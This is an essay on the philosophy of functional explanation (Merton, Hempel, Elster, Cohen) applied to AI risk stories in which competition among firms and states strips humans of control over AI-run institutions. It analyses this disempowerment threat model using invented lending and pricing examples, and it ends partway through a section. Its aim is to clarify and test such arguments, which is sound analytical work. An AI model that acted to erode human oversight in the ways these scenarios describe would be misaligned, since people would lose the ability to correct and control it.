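# Functional explanation in AI risk stories about competition, Moloch and agentless processes

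## What a functional explanation is, and why AI risk stories need one

Many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) feature a machine whose goals conflict with people's and which takes control to achieve them. Others involve neither such a machine nor a human villain. In these stories, people lose control of companies, markets or armies through competitive pressure, or through a process that would run the same way whoever carried it out.

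Such stories usually take place in a multipolar scenario, a future in which many AI systems, firms or states hold power. They interest researchers partly because nothing has to malfunction. Even if every AI system did exactly what its user or owner wanted (single-system alignment), competition among the owners could still leave people as a whole without a say.

Saying that "competitive pressure" causes an outcome doesn't identify who or what brings it about. If the claim is true, ordinary events must produce the outcome. Boards might dismiss their human traders because they fear a rival, lenders might back only the cheapest producers, or firms that keep human staff might go bankrupt. Each of these mechanisms would leave different evidence, and preventing the outcome would require a different response to each.

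Social scientists were arguing about functional explanation long before AI came into it. For much of the twentieth century they explained rituals, governments and the division of labour by their benefits to society or to some group within it. Critics have found such explanations mysterious because the purposes in them generally belong to no individual, as *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* points out. *Functional Explanation in Economics* finds that economists still make tacit functional arguments throughout the discipline, in both orthodox and Marxian work, despite the current distaste for them.

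### Aims, causes and functions

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, imagines someone pointing at the gnomon of a sundial (the part that casts the shadow) and asking why it is there. The answer is that its shadow tells the time. This is an intentional explanation, which explains an action by the aims and beliefs of whoever did it. Somebody wanted to know the time, believed that a rod in that position would help, and put it there.

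Cummins then changes the history. The "sundial" is really a fragment of a ruined building, which fell onto a zodiac mosaic and stuck. Local people have told the time by it for centuries, so its use is the same as before. But now the stone is there because a building collapsed, not because it tells the time. This is an ordinary causal explanation in terms of earlier events, with no reference to anyone's purpose or the stone's usefulness.

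A functional explanation explains why something exists or persists by citing its effects. For example, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Nobody put the hearts there, so the explanation can't appeal to anyone's intentions, but it still cites what hearts do and not only what came before them. Cummins rejects this use of functions. He thinks a thing's function can explain its presence only if the thing is an artifact or part of one, and that the heart's function instead explains circulation.

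The claim about competitive pressure fits each of these patterns. On an intentional reading, some executives or AI systems want humans out of the way. On an ordinary causal reading, trading gets faster, people can't follow it, and they stop trying. On a functional reading, arrangements without human overseers exist and spread because of something they do, such as saving money. The intentional reading reintroduces a villain. If a writer wants competition itself to explain the outcome, the functional reading is the obvious candidate, though a strategic dilemma (below) is another.

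In *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, the sociologists Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) separate two questions that are easily confused in talk of functions, why something is there and how it works. A knife that someone uses to tighten screws has the role of a screwdriver, but that role doesn't explain why knives exist. It is not always clear whether classic authors kept the questions apart. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa credit Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, with doing so, while *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* attributes to him the claim that the division of labour exists in order to promote solidarity. The questions are also easy to confuse in AI stories. A writer can describe in convincing detail how an economy of AI-run firms would operate, with each firm buying from the others and no human anywhere, without giving any reason why the economy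 would come to look like that.

### How an effect can help to explain its own cause

Explaining the heart by circulation raises a puzzle. A heart has to exist before it can pump anything, so the explanation seems to come later than the thing it explains, and causes don't work backwards in time.

Intentional explanations avoid the puzzle because, as Cummins notes, the designer's belief that an object will do something helps to cause the object, and the belief comes first. Where there is no designer, the explanation has to cover a kind of item over time rather than a single item. The effects of past hearts, for example, can help to explain present hearts. This requires a feedback loop, a causal path by which an effect of a practice, organ or rule acts back to keep or spread it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe two varieties.

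In selection, variants that do better survive, grow or are copied more than others. The white fur of Arctic animals is an example. Some animals happen to be paler than others, and the paler ones escape detection more often. They leave more offspring, which inherit the fur. Each cause comes before its effect. Animals have white fur today because it helped earlier animals, and none of them had to know this. The same could happen among firms. If some firms let an AI system set prices without human approval and have lower costs, they could take customers from the others. After some years most of the surviving firms could work this way, without any manager having changed their mind.

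In reinforcement, one agent or system repeats what was rewarded. For example, a firm drops one human approval step, sees its profits rise, and drops another. It needs no rivals for this, only some way of registering the reward and responding to it. Selection and reinforcement therefore call for different evidence. To show selection, one would track which firms grow and which fail and check that the practice in question helps explain the difference, while to show reinforcement, one would follow the same firm over time.

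Selection also has limits that matter a good deal for predictions. It can explain why a variant spread but not where it came from, and it can't operate without differences between firms. It can also stop. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that the variant then loses its function but may persist through inertia, like the human appendix.

Selection also doesn't always favour efficiency. Organisations often adopt a technology or procedure because it looks legitimate, which helps them attract ambitious staff or win grants and contracts. That is still selection, since the adopters do better. But a firm that puts an AI system in charge because investors admire such firms is under a different pressure from a firm whose AI system makes better decisions, and the first pressure could disappear if investors' tastes changed.

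### Strategic dilemmas

An outcome that everyone dislikes can also arise without a feedback loop. In a strategic dilemma, each party makes its best choice given the others' choices, and all of them end up worse off than they could have been.

Suppose two rival lenders use AI to decide on loans, and each can keep or dismiss the human staff who check the decisions. If both keep their checkers, each earns 3 (the numbers are invented). If only one dismisses them, it undercuts the other and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both dismiss them, a price war cancels the savings and each earns 2. If the rival keeps its checkers, a lender earns 4 by dismissing its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival dismisses its checkers, the lender earns 2 by dismissing its own and 1 by keeping them. Each lender therefore earns more by dismissing its checkers whatever the other does, so both dismiss them and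 earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3.

This result has no functional explanation, because the bad outcome has no effect that helps sustain it. Nobody keeps or loses staff because of what happened to earlier lenders. Each choice has an intentional explanation, and the choices together produce the outcome. This can happen once, between two parties, in an afternoon. But a dilemma needs parties who understand their situation well enough to respond to it. Selection doesn't, and it acted on the Arctic animals without their making any choice.

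This affects what one could do about it. Both lenders prefer 3 to 2, so both have reason to accept a rule that binds them equally. Under selection, the existing firms' preferences matter less, because a newcomer that never accepted the rule can grow at their expense. A dilemma also depends on the payoffs. If human checkers catch enough expensive mistakes that a lender who dismisses them while the other keeps them gets 2.5 instead of 4, then two lenders who both keep their checkers have no reason to stop. Firms compete over many things without ending up worse off, so a story about racing firms has to include some reason to think that the payoffs have the order that creates a dilemma.

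### Merton and the rain ceremony

The American sociologist Robert Merton made the best-known attempt to put functional analysis in order. He complained that sociologists kept confusing people's motives with the consequences of their actions. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) calls a consequence a manifest function if it helps some person, group or social system to adjust and the participants intended it. A latent function helps in the same way, but the participants neither intend nor recognise it.

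Merton's example is the ceremonies that the Hopi, a Pueblo people of the American Southwest, hold to bring rain. Meteorologists agree that the ceremonies don't bring rain, but Merton argues that calling them superstition is name-calling and explains nothing. If we ask what the ceremonies do for the people who hold them, we may find that they strengthen the group's sense of unity by gathering its scattered members for a common activity.

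This is a good observation about the ceremony's effects, but it explains why the Hopi go on holding the ceremony only if the sense of unity somehow leads to the next one. Groups that gave up their ceremonies might have drifted apart, leaving only the groups that kept them (selection). People might enjoy the gathering and come back for that reason (reinforcement). Or the elders might notice the good it does and make sure that it happens, in which case the explanation is intentional and the function was never latent. Merton does not settle which of these is at work, if any. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster later made this kind of feedback loop one of his five conditions for a functional explanation.

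Merton both criticized and reformed functionalism. *Functionalism in Sociology* quotes the view, held by some of his predecessors, that every custom "fulfils some vital function" and is an indispensable part of a working whole. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa set out the three assumptions that Merton attacked. The first is that the parts of a society fit together into a unity; Merton thought that how well they fit has to be established case by case. The second is that every part does something vital for the whole, which rules out customs that do harm or that help one group at the expense of another. The third is that the parts are irreplaceable, though quite different arrangements might meet the same need.

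All of these relied on a picture of society as an organism with needs and a drive to survive. Conservatives could use the picture to warn against tampering with institutions. Some Marxists used it too, with capitalism as the organism and the state as the organ that keeps it alive. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that attributing goals to society or capitalism is as mistaken as attributing them to the air we breathe. The same goes for any AI story in which "the system" wants growth or "competition" demands the removal of people. This may be harmless shorthand for a feedback loop that the author could describe, but if the author can't describe one, the story is again treating society as an organism.

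Merton's vocabulary fits AI stories imperfectly. The loss of human control in these stories is unintended, but it is hardly unrecognised, since people publish warnings about it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think that this is the normal case, and that very few recurring practices have benefits that nobody has noticed. They see no reason to require that the benefits go unnoticed, and worry that this requirement makes a claim harder to refute. The loss of control also isn't a function for humanity in Merton's sense, since it doesn't help humanity adjust to anything. If it has a function, it is for a narrower group, such as the firms that save money, and whoever tells the story should name that group.

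### Hempel and the artificial heart

In a 1959 essay, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel asked whether a functional claim gives us any reason to expect the thing it is supposed to explain. He began by separating the heart's function, circulating blood, from its other effects, such as making a thumping sound. Circulation counts as the function because it secures a condition that the organism needs in order to work properly, and the sound doesn't.

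Cummins sets out the argument that Hempel examined. An animal is working adequately in its surroundings. It can do so only if its blood circulates. If it had a heart, its blood would circulate. Therefore it has a heart.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might circulate the blood. We can make the argument valid by changing a premise to say that the condition would be met *only* if the animal had a heart. But that premise is false, since surgeons have fitted artificial pumps that keep vertebrates alive. Hempel's dilemma is that the argument is either invalid or has a false premise. Anything that could do the same job as the heart is a functional equivalent, and because equivalents exist, we can infer at most that the animal has something that circulates its blood.

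Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, defended the stricter version. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) he argued that saying chlorophyll's function is to enable photosynthesis means that plants need chlorophyll for photosynthesis, which was true of green plants as far as anyone knew. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he was concerned with actual living systems, not everything logically possible. Cummins replies that the function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, yet in normal circumstances the person could do without it because they also have a right one.

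Cummins thinks functional explanation has a more basic problem than functional equivalents. We can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that high. Similarly, even if we could deduce that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates, we wouldn't have explained why the heart is there, because the deduction would leave out whatever caused it.

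A history of selection may not remove Hempel's difficulty, even though it seems to supply this missing cause. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that accounts based on a trait's history face the difficulty too, since the function alone doesn't explain why this trait became common rather than another that does the same thing. This seems right, though a history can explain why, but only if we add facts about which variants existed and what disadvantages each had.

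If competition favours low costs, surviving AI users will have some way of keeping costs low, but it needn't be AI systems that work without human control. AI systems with light human supervision might be nearly as cheap, or cheaper once lawsuits are included. A story that predicts AI systems without human control therefore needs an argument that such functional equivalents are worse or unavailable.

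Hempel's example of the heart's thumping sound applies here too. In the pricing example, selection favours lower costs, so the practice of handing over decisions spreads because it saves money. The loss of human control is a by-product, and the saving would explain it only as long as the two occur together. If someone found a cheap way to hand over the work and keep control, selection for low costs would not prevent its use.

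### Stinchcombe, Nagel and the thermostat

In 1968 the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe defined a functional explanation as one in which the consequences of a behaviour or arrangement are an essential part of what causes it. His definition does not mention the needs of society. He described the causal structure as error correction, or negative feedback.

A heating system with a thermostat has this structure in its simplest form. It has a goal, such as 20 degrees on the dial; a monitor, which in older models is a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes; and an effector, the boiler, which can change the temperature. When the room cools to 18 degrees, the strip bends until it closes a switch and the boiler fires. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the boiler stops. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the disturbance. If any one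 of the three parts were missing, the room's temperature would just follow the weather.

A social practice can work like this too. Suppose that danger makes fishermen afraid, fear leads them to perform magic before a voyage, and the magic calms them enough to put to sea. The tolerable level of fear is the set goal, the fishermen's feelings are the monitor, and the magic is the effector. This explanation can be tested, unlike "magic serves society", because it implies that the same fishermen should perform less magic when they fish in safe waters.

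*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) returns to Nagel's 1977 account, which uses two properties to recognise goal-directed processes from the outside. Persistence means that a system makes internal adjustments that keep it on course when something disturbs it. Plasticity means that it can reach the same end by different paths and from different starting points. The human body keeps the water content of the blood near 90 per cent in this way, whether the person has been drinking or sweating. A thermostat also has both properties, since the boiler runs for longer when someone opens a window. Neither needs a mind, so a goal-directed process in this sense can figure in a story without villains.

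Nagel saw that the two properties cover too many things. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, and it will roll back there after a nudge. He didn't want to call the marble goal-directed, so he added a requirement to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure, but the intuition behind it is clear enough. The marble makes no adjustments of its own, so if someone tilts the bowl, it settles somewhere else.

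Evolution by natural selection is also not goal-directed on the standard view. According to Okasha, Darwinism leaves us with goal-directed organisms but requires us to give up the idea that the process that made them has a goal. So showing that there is selection among firms or AI systems is not enough to show that the process would get around obstacles to reach a particular end. Some AI risk stories seem to claim that it would, including Andrew Critch's account of processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out their steps.

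The difference would show up when somebody interferes, for example by passing a law that requires a human to approve every large loan. If competition between lenders is like the marble, the law tilts the bowl. Lenders hire people to approve loans, and the industry settles into a new arrangement with humans in it. If competition is like the thermostat, something detects the lost profit and acts to restore it. Lenders move abroad, lobby for repeal, or hire one person to approve ten thousand loans a day. In that case, it makes sense to ask who or what is watching the profits, what level it is trying to restore, and by what means.

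## Elster's demand for a feedback loop, and Cohen's defence of explaining without one

Anyone can open a thermostat and find the parts by which an effect helps to sustain its own cause, but nobody can open up an economy in the same way. Jon Elster and the philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed about how much people may claim when they can see that a practice is useful and that it persists, but can't trace how its usefulness makes it persist. Elster thought they could claim very little, while Cohen thought they could claim a good deal more. Both men had long worked sympathetically on Marx. Their main exchange appeared in *Theory and Society*, volume 11, issue 4 (1982), and *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986) collected further essays by both. Someone who warns that competition will take control away from people, but can't describe the steps, is roughly in the position that Cohen defended.

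### The five conditions

Elster (1983), in *Explaining Technical Change*, set out the main methods of scientific explanation and then used them to judge theories of why tools and techniques change. For functional explanation he gave five conditions, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote. Take a practice X, one of its effects F, and a group of people Z. According to Elster, F explains X if and only if:

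1. X has the effect F.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X don't intend F.
4. The people in Z don't recognise F, or at least don't recognise that X causes it.
5. F maintains X by a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Merton's rain ceremony meets the first four conditions if he was right about it, and that still leaves the fifth open.

The first condition is easy to mistake for the fifth. In Williams (2004), *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, the notes of an American university seminar, a student discusses a cereal advertisement citing a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. The student objects that the children's social class might account for both the breakfasts and the marks. The teacher comments that this is a fair worry, but a different one from Elster's. Elster would grant that breakfast improves marks. To explain breakfast by its function,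 one would also have to show that better marks lead children to go on eating it.

Elster argues that people who offer functional explanations usually point to a benefit and assume this last link. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call this objection the missing-mechanism critique and regard it as the most important part of his account.

The shortcut makes a theory very hard to refute. Some Marxists explained whatever the state did by its benefits to capitalism. According to the summary in Williams, Elster complained that they could choose among three kinds of benefit. A law might serve the individual capitalist who wants profits at any price. If it limited profits, they could say it served the capitalist class, which has to restrain its greedier members. If the whole class hated it, they could say it served "Capital" by making the system look legitimate. Elster adds in Roemer's collection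 that one can stop tracing the consequences wherever it is convenient, so a policy that does harm this year may still count as useful because of its effects in twenty years. Cohen agreed, writing that such theorists seldom say what evidence would weaken their claim and so count every action of the state as confirming it.

Writers can similarly use competitive pressure to explain opposite outcomes. If a bank dismisses its loan officers, a writer can say that competition forced it to cut costs, and if the bank keeps them, that competition forced it to reassure its customers. Either explanation may be true, but a writer who would give whichever one fits hasn't yet said anything about competition that could turn out to be false.

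### Why biologists can leave the loop out

Biologists don't usually trace the loop either. They say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, and they aren't expected to reconstruct how the stripes evolved. The philosopher Garson explains that this claim is legitimate because of a history of selection, like the one behind white fur in the Arctic. A biologist may not know the details of that history, but knows what kind of process would have produced the stripes.

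Elster accepted this for biology but denied that social scientists have anything comparable to fall back on. The blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012) quotes the reason he gave in 1982, that "there is no sociological analogy to the theory of natural selection". The blogger finds this puzzling, since Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett had both proposed such an analogy in their work on memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another). If people reproduce patterns of behaviour, and some patterns do better than others, that seems to be a form of selection.

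Elster gave a more careful argument in the essay that Roemer collected. Organisms and institutions both adapt to surroundings that keep changing, so the outcome depends on whether they adapt faster than their surroundings change. Elster thought that a social institution's surroundings generally change so quickly, compared with the speed at which it adapts, that it rarely gets near an equilibrium. He also noted that a process without foresight can't aim ahead of a moving target, as a hunter does with a bird, and can only move towards where the target is now.

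Suppose that a badly run lender takes five years to go bankrupt, while the cheapest way to run a lender changes every year (the numbers are invented). The lenders in business today would then be the ones whose methods were cheap some years ago, so we couldn't explain those methods by their present usefulness. Managers can read forecasts and buy an AI system before they need it, but then their beliefs and aims explain the purchase, which makes the explanation intentional.

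This argument supports a weaker claim than Elster's flat statement of 1982. It concerns relative speeds, which can be measured and might differ between, for example, steelworks and software companies. Williams quotes Elster as having no objection to explaining market behaviour by natural selection among competing firms, though he later cited a "vigorous rebuttal" of the idea. So his position didn't rule out functional explanation by competition, but the analogy with biology wasn't enough to justify one. It also had to be shown that selection was fast enough in the particular industry.

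### Cohen's reply: knowing why before knowing how

Cohen's interest in functional explanation came from a problem in Marx. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he read Marx as holding that a society's productive power explains its economic structure, which explains its laws. Yet laws also affect the economy. A factory owner can keep other people out of the factory because the law gives him a right to it, and the police will enforce that right. The problem is how the economic structure can explain the law if the law gives the owner his economic power.

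Cohen answered that the law exists *because* it sustains an economy of that kind. The law's effect on the economy is then no longer a problem for Marx's explanation but part of it. Cohen knew of no other reading that made Marx consistent, so he couldn't give up functional explanation without giving up the theory.

Suppose that factories grow larger, and that larger factories make shoes more cheaply. Cohen's functional explanation is that the factories grew because the industry was one in which growth would make shoes cheaper. This was true before any factory expanded, so the explanation runs forwards in time like any other. Neither the cheaper shoes nor the fact that growth caused them could explain the growth, because both came after it.

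An explanation of this form can rest on a general law. Cohen called it a consequence law, a generalisation that a thing comes about when it would have a certain effect. Elster's example, in Roemer's collection, concerns movement from lower classes into higher ones:

*Whenever social mobility would make a society more prosperous, social mobility occurs.*

With A for social mobility and B for prosperity, the law is "If (if A, then B), then A." The inner "if A, then B" has to mean "A would bring about B". If we read it as the plain "if" of elementary logic, the formula implies that A is true whatever B is, so every society would have social mobility. The law is about a disposition that a society has before the mobility begins.

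Cohen argued that he didn't need Elster's loop, because we can know *that* one thing explains another without knowing *how*. A child who sees someone strike a match and sees it burst into flame knows that it lit because someone struck it, even if the child knows nothing of friction or oxygen. Cohen thought we could be in the same position with functional explanations. If a researcher found that factories in an industry grew whenever growth would cut costs, and not otherwise, that would be good reason to believe that the savings explained the growth. Wise managers might have planned it, or competition might have weeded out the small factories, but the researcher wouldn't need to know which.

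Cohen's main precedent is biology. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flying easier, and it was reasonable to believe this before anyone had a good account of how the bones' usefulness could bring them about. Lamarck proposed a wrong account before Darwin found the right one. On Cohen's view, Darwin showed why the older explanation had been a good one, rather than replacing it. Cohen also imagines someone ignorant of genetics and evolution who finds that species after species of insect develops resistance to the pesticides farmers spray on them. This person would naturally conclude that the insects develop resistance because it protects them, and would be right.

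The insects are a strong case because the correlation is so good. It covers many species and many pesticides, and the resistance is specific and appears only after the spraying. Cohen admits that historians and social scientists may never have cases this clear, but answers that their other explanations also rest on weaker evidence than natural scientists can demand. That seems a fair defence against the charge that functional explanations are uniquely bad, though it doesn't show that any particular one is good.

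Cohen also didn't think that a thing's usefulness was enough to explain it. He imagines ten communities without a religion, each about to fall apart because it lacks one. A prophet visits all ten. Nine ignore him and perish. The tenth takes up his religion because the people there like his looks, and it survives. Their need for a religion doesn't explain why they have one.

Cohen used "elaboration" to mean a fuller account of how a thing's function explains it, and described four kinds. In a *purposive* elaboration, managers know that large factories are cheaper and build them for that reason. In a *Darwinian* one, some managers expand for other reasons, such as prestige, and competition favours the firms that expanded. In a *Lamarckian* one, the thing changes through use, as a body of ideas might shift a little each time a new class takes it up. The fourth kind is a special case of the purposive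 one, in which people deceive themselves about what they are doing. Several can operate at once, or one after another.

Suppose Cohen's researcher found a similar pattern in banks, with each bank removing human approval from loans just when doing so would save money. This would be real knowledge and would help us predict which banks would do so next, but it would give a regulator little guidance on how to intervene. If managers are removing approval on purpose, the regulator can change their minds with a fine. If the banks that keep human approval are going bankrupt, persuading today's managers won't help for long. The consequence law is the same in both cases, so the regulator can distinguish them only by the elaboration.

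Cohen admitted that nobody had a good answer to the question of *how* productive power selects the economic structure that suits it, and he called the answers in his own book not very satisfactory.

### Laws that hold without explaining

A consequence law can be true without explaining anything. Elster shows this with an example adapted from the historian Paul Veyne. In classical antiquity, poor people mostly accepted their subjection, which was useful to their rulers. According to Veyne, the rulers did nothing to bring this about. People who can't change a miserable situation tend to resign themselves to it, because it is painful to go on wanting what they can't have. Severe inequality produces this resignation and also makes it most useful to rulers. So there is a true consequence law that whenever resignation would be useful to the rulers, it occurs. But it doesn't occur because it is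 useful, since severe inequality causes both the resignation and its usefulness.

The same thing could happen in a bank. Suppose trained loan officers become scarce. Their wages rise, so removing them would save money, and many of their posts stay empty because nobody applies. The scarcity would empty these posts even if the savings made no difference to anyone. But an observer who saw human approval disappear just when its disappearance would save money might wrongly conclude that the savings explain it.

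Elster also raises the problem of pre-emption. In a variant of Veyne's story, the rulers stand ready to manipulate their subjects into resignation whenever it doesn't arise by itself. There is then a mechanism behind the law, because the rulers would bring about resignation for its usefulness. But in any given case the subjects may have resigned themselves without the rulers doing anything, and then the law guarantees their resignation without explaining it.

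Pre-emption matters for prevention. Suppose a bank dismisses its loan officers because its director has been reading about AI, but competition would have forced the bank to do it two years later. Talking the director out of it would delay the dismissals by two years. In the case of the scarce loan officers, by contrast, training more would solve the problem, because no other cause would produce it.

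To tell a real consequence law from a spurious one, Cohen says in a passage Williams quotes, "we look for appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances". In the example from antiquity, one would look for a society with severe inequality in which resignation was no use to anyone in power. If the poor were resigned there too, usefulness to the powerful can't be what explains resignation. This is a good method, and people test ordinary causal claims the same way. It only needs enough cases that differ in the right ways.

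Elster's objection to Cohen's proposal is mainly practical. In Roemer's collection he grants that he hadn't done justice to it before, and that "on the level of principle it is hard to fault it". But consequence laws in history have very few instances to support them. The rise of capitalism, he points out, seems to be the only instance of the law that Cohen needs to explain it. He also thinks that a researcher with a year to spend would learn more by looking for a mechanism than by looking for further instances. The effects in these laws are also hard to pin down, because "beneficial" is too vague and no one can establish that an effect is "optimal". It is hard to say, for example, exactly when capitalism became the best available way to develop industry.

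The shortage of instances is worse for AI stories. Capitalism arose at least once, but no society has yet lost control of its affairs to competing AI systems, so there can't be a well-supported consequence law about that outcome. There might be one about something smaller, such as firms handing a particular kind of decision to AI, which many have had the chance to do. But the step from the smaller law to the larger outcome would need its own argument, and it is hard to see what that could be except an account of the mechanism.

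Elster also gave up his earlier claim that one can improve a functional explanation only by producing the full loop. He uses the example of social mobility, which brings able people into the ruling class and so makes the society more prosperous. Prosperity makes the regime look legitimate, so people try to rise within it instead of overthrowing it. Prosperity also creates good positions to rise into. The desire to rise and the opportunity to do so together produce more mobility, which completes the loop.

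Somebody who knew only that mobility occurs when it would bring prosperity could then learn that prosperity leads to legitimacy and opportunity, and that mobility occurs when it would have *those* effects. This explanation is better because it leaves less room for a common cause or a rival mechanism. It is still functional, since it doesn't say how legitimacy leads back to mobility. Each further step narrows that gap, and when the gap closes we have a causal explanation. Elster therefore called functional explanation second-best, and he still thought that looking for the whole loop was the only workable way to do research.

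So Elster and Cohen ended up fairly close. Roemer describes their remaining difference as one about whether we must understand the mechanism before we can consider an event explained. That could be settled by adopting either side's definition of "explained". The practical question is how far we can rely on an explanation, and on that Elster had the stronger position, at least for events that have happened once or not at all.

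### Game theory, and what Cohen thought it left out

Elster wanted Marxists to replace their functional explanations with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists start with people's preferences and work out what each person will do, given that the others are solving the same problem. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the rest.

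The 2012 blog post on *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* describes his example of a strike. Each worker would most like the others to strike while he keeps earning, then for everyone to strike, then for nobody to, and least of all to strike alone. The two lenders who dismiss their checkers have the same payoffs, which lead to the same kind of result. Nobody strikes, although all would be better off if everyone did.

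But workers do strike, so something is missing, and Elster suggests three possibilities. The workers may expect to deal with one another for years, in which case it can pay to cooperate now so that others will cooperate later. They may have come to care about one another, so that each would rather strike as long as the others do, which game theorists call an assurance game. Or they may not be fully rational. These possibilities lead to different predictions. If workers stand by one another even when they know they are about to part for good, then long-term self-interest can't be the explanation. Pointing out that strikes are useful to the working class would not have suggested checking for this.

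Elster's discussion of labour-saving inventions is closer to the subject of AI. Inventions tend to save labour when wages rise. One Marxist explanation was that this is in the interest of capital, because machines reduce the demand for workers and so keep wages down. Elster objects that capital isn't a collective actor "with eyes that see and hands that move". There are only particular firms, and nobody has suggested that they meet to choose the direction of invention.

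Looking at the single firm doesn't help much. As the economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out, a firm that faces higher wages has reason to switch to the more mechanised of the techniques it already knows. Once it has switched, it has no special reason to look for *new* techniques that save labour, since a pound saved on machinery is worth just as much. It might have a reason if it expected wages to go on rising, but they will do so only if other firms fail to mechanise. Searching for labour-saving techniques is therefore worthwhile if, and only if, the other firms aren't searching for them. If all firms are equally clever, game theory yields no definite prediction.

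Elster admits that his favourite tool fails here, and he turns to ordinary causes. The economic historian Paul David suggested that firms move towards mechanised techniques as wages rise, and that these techniques happen to improve faster. Or managers may notice labour more because its price has just gone up. Companies may build AI systems to replace people rather than assist them, but anyone who argues that they will do so because it suits the owners of capital needs to supply one of these mechanisms or a different one.

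Elster names further limits of game theory. It takes people's preferences as given, though social life shapes them. Some games have several equilibria and no obvious way to choose between them. And people aren't always rational, especially when they decide in groups.

Cohen objected instead that game theory could not replace functional explanation at the centre of Marxist theory, though he allowed that it was very useful for some of what Marxists care about, including alliances, strikes and the strategies of revolutionaries. Class struggle, he says, is the immediate cause of historical change, and game theory can help to explain how particular struggles go. Marx also wanted to know why one class wins in the end. His answer was that the winning class is the one best able to develop the productive power available at the time. Marx thought that workers who took power too early would lose it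 again.

The general point holds even if this isn't true of classes. A table of payoffs may explain why two AI companies cut short their safety tests in the same month. It doesn't explain why another company would have cut its tests short if these two hadn't. A writer who claims that it would have happened anyway is making Cohen's kind of claim, and needs either a well-supported law or a mechanism that would still operate if the companies were different.

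### Using the mechanism to defend functional explanation

Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's view of explanation can give an adequate account of functional explanation, regardless of Elster's own opinion, and that Cohen's can't. Cohen's view is "nomological", meaning that to explain something is to bring it under a law, while Elster's is mechanical, meaning that to explain something is to show the process that produced it.

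The resigned poor of antiquity suggest why this might be so. If a law were enough, their resignation would have a functional explanation, and it plainly doesn't. Asking for the process excludes this case but keeps the genuine ones, including the zebras and any practice that spread among firms because the firms that adopted it grew. Elster's demand for a loop then separates good functional explanations from bad ones.

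Elster also objected that functional explanations bring in strange collective beings, such as Capital or Humanity, which somehow act for themselves. Schwartz replies that this objection depends on an implausible form of methodological individualism, the doctrine that social scientists should explain social facts through individual people. The teacher's comments in Williams contain a simpler answer, that selection in a market needs no collective being because it operates entirely through individuals, such as managers, buyers and sellers. The explanation is still functional, because a firm may have profitable habits that nobody chose for the sake of profit.

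If a functional explanation depends on a feedback loop, we need to know what counts as one. Garson defines a function of a trait as an activity that caused the trait's "differential reproduction", or its "differential retention", in a population. Retention covers things that make no copies of themselves. For example, a baby learns that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a soft one, so it keeps the piercing cry and drops the soft one. Garson thinks some social institutions may acquire functions this way, when one outlasts another because of something it does.

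Critics answered with the example of rocks on a beach. The soft rocks wear away first, and after a long time only the hard ones remain, because they are hard. But nobody would say that hardness is *for* resisting the sea, or that a rock which crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson includes the words "in a population" to exclude such cases, and he concedes that his earlier statements of the theory created problems he could have avoided. Business statistics can mislead in the same way. If many firms close in a recession and most of the survivors use AI, the survivors may only have outlasted the others, as the hard rocks did. We would still have to show that firms with AI took customers or capital from the others, or that other firms copied them.

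### Four forms of argument in place of the five conditions

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa see merit in Elster's scheme but eventually replace it. They like that his conditions mention a particular group, because this rules out appeals to the needs of society and allows for practices that help some people at the expense of others. They also accept his complaint about missing mechanisms. But they call the third and fourth conditions, which require that nobody intend or recognise the benefit, "an enormous mistake".

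One of their reasons comes from Merton. His famous example of latent functions was the political machine, a kind of party organisation that did favours for voters outside the law. The people who ran it knew what they were doing, so "latent" meant little more than "unofficial". Another reason is that the fourth condition required Elster to reject learning from reward as a functional explanation, because people who repeat rewarded behaviour generally notice the reward. Yet such learning is reinforcement, one of the clearest feedback loops there is. The two conditions also misled sociologists. Once they were looking for benefits that nobody had noticed, they were tempted to suppose that somebody was hiding them, and a generation came to think of functional explanations as a sort of conspiracy theory.

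Most AI stories fail Elster's third and fourth conditions. A bank that lets an AI system approve loans does so to save money, and says so to its shareholders. For Elster the explanation is therefore intentional. If we drop the two conditions, we can ask whether the savings also keep the practice going in some other way, for instance by letting such banks buy up the rest. If they do, managers changing their minds would not be enough to end the practice.

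Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa replace the five conditions with four forms of argument, based on their two questions about a thing, why it is there and how it works. A thing's *proper function* is the effect that explains why it is there, through a history of selection or reinforcement. A *role function* is whatever the thing now contributes to a larger system or a goal, like the knife's use as a screwdriver.

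A **history of selection** explains how an actual practice spread or survived because of one of its effects. It has to show where the variants came from, what process favoured some of them, and that the effect made the difference. A designer's intention isn't enough, since things often spread for other reasons. The makers of the first air-filled bicycle tyres, for example, wanted to reduce vibration, but producers later sold them as a way to go faster. The alternative to a history of selection is that one thing happened after another without any selection.

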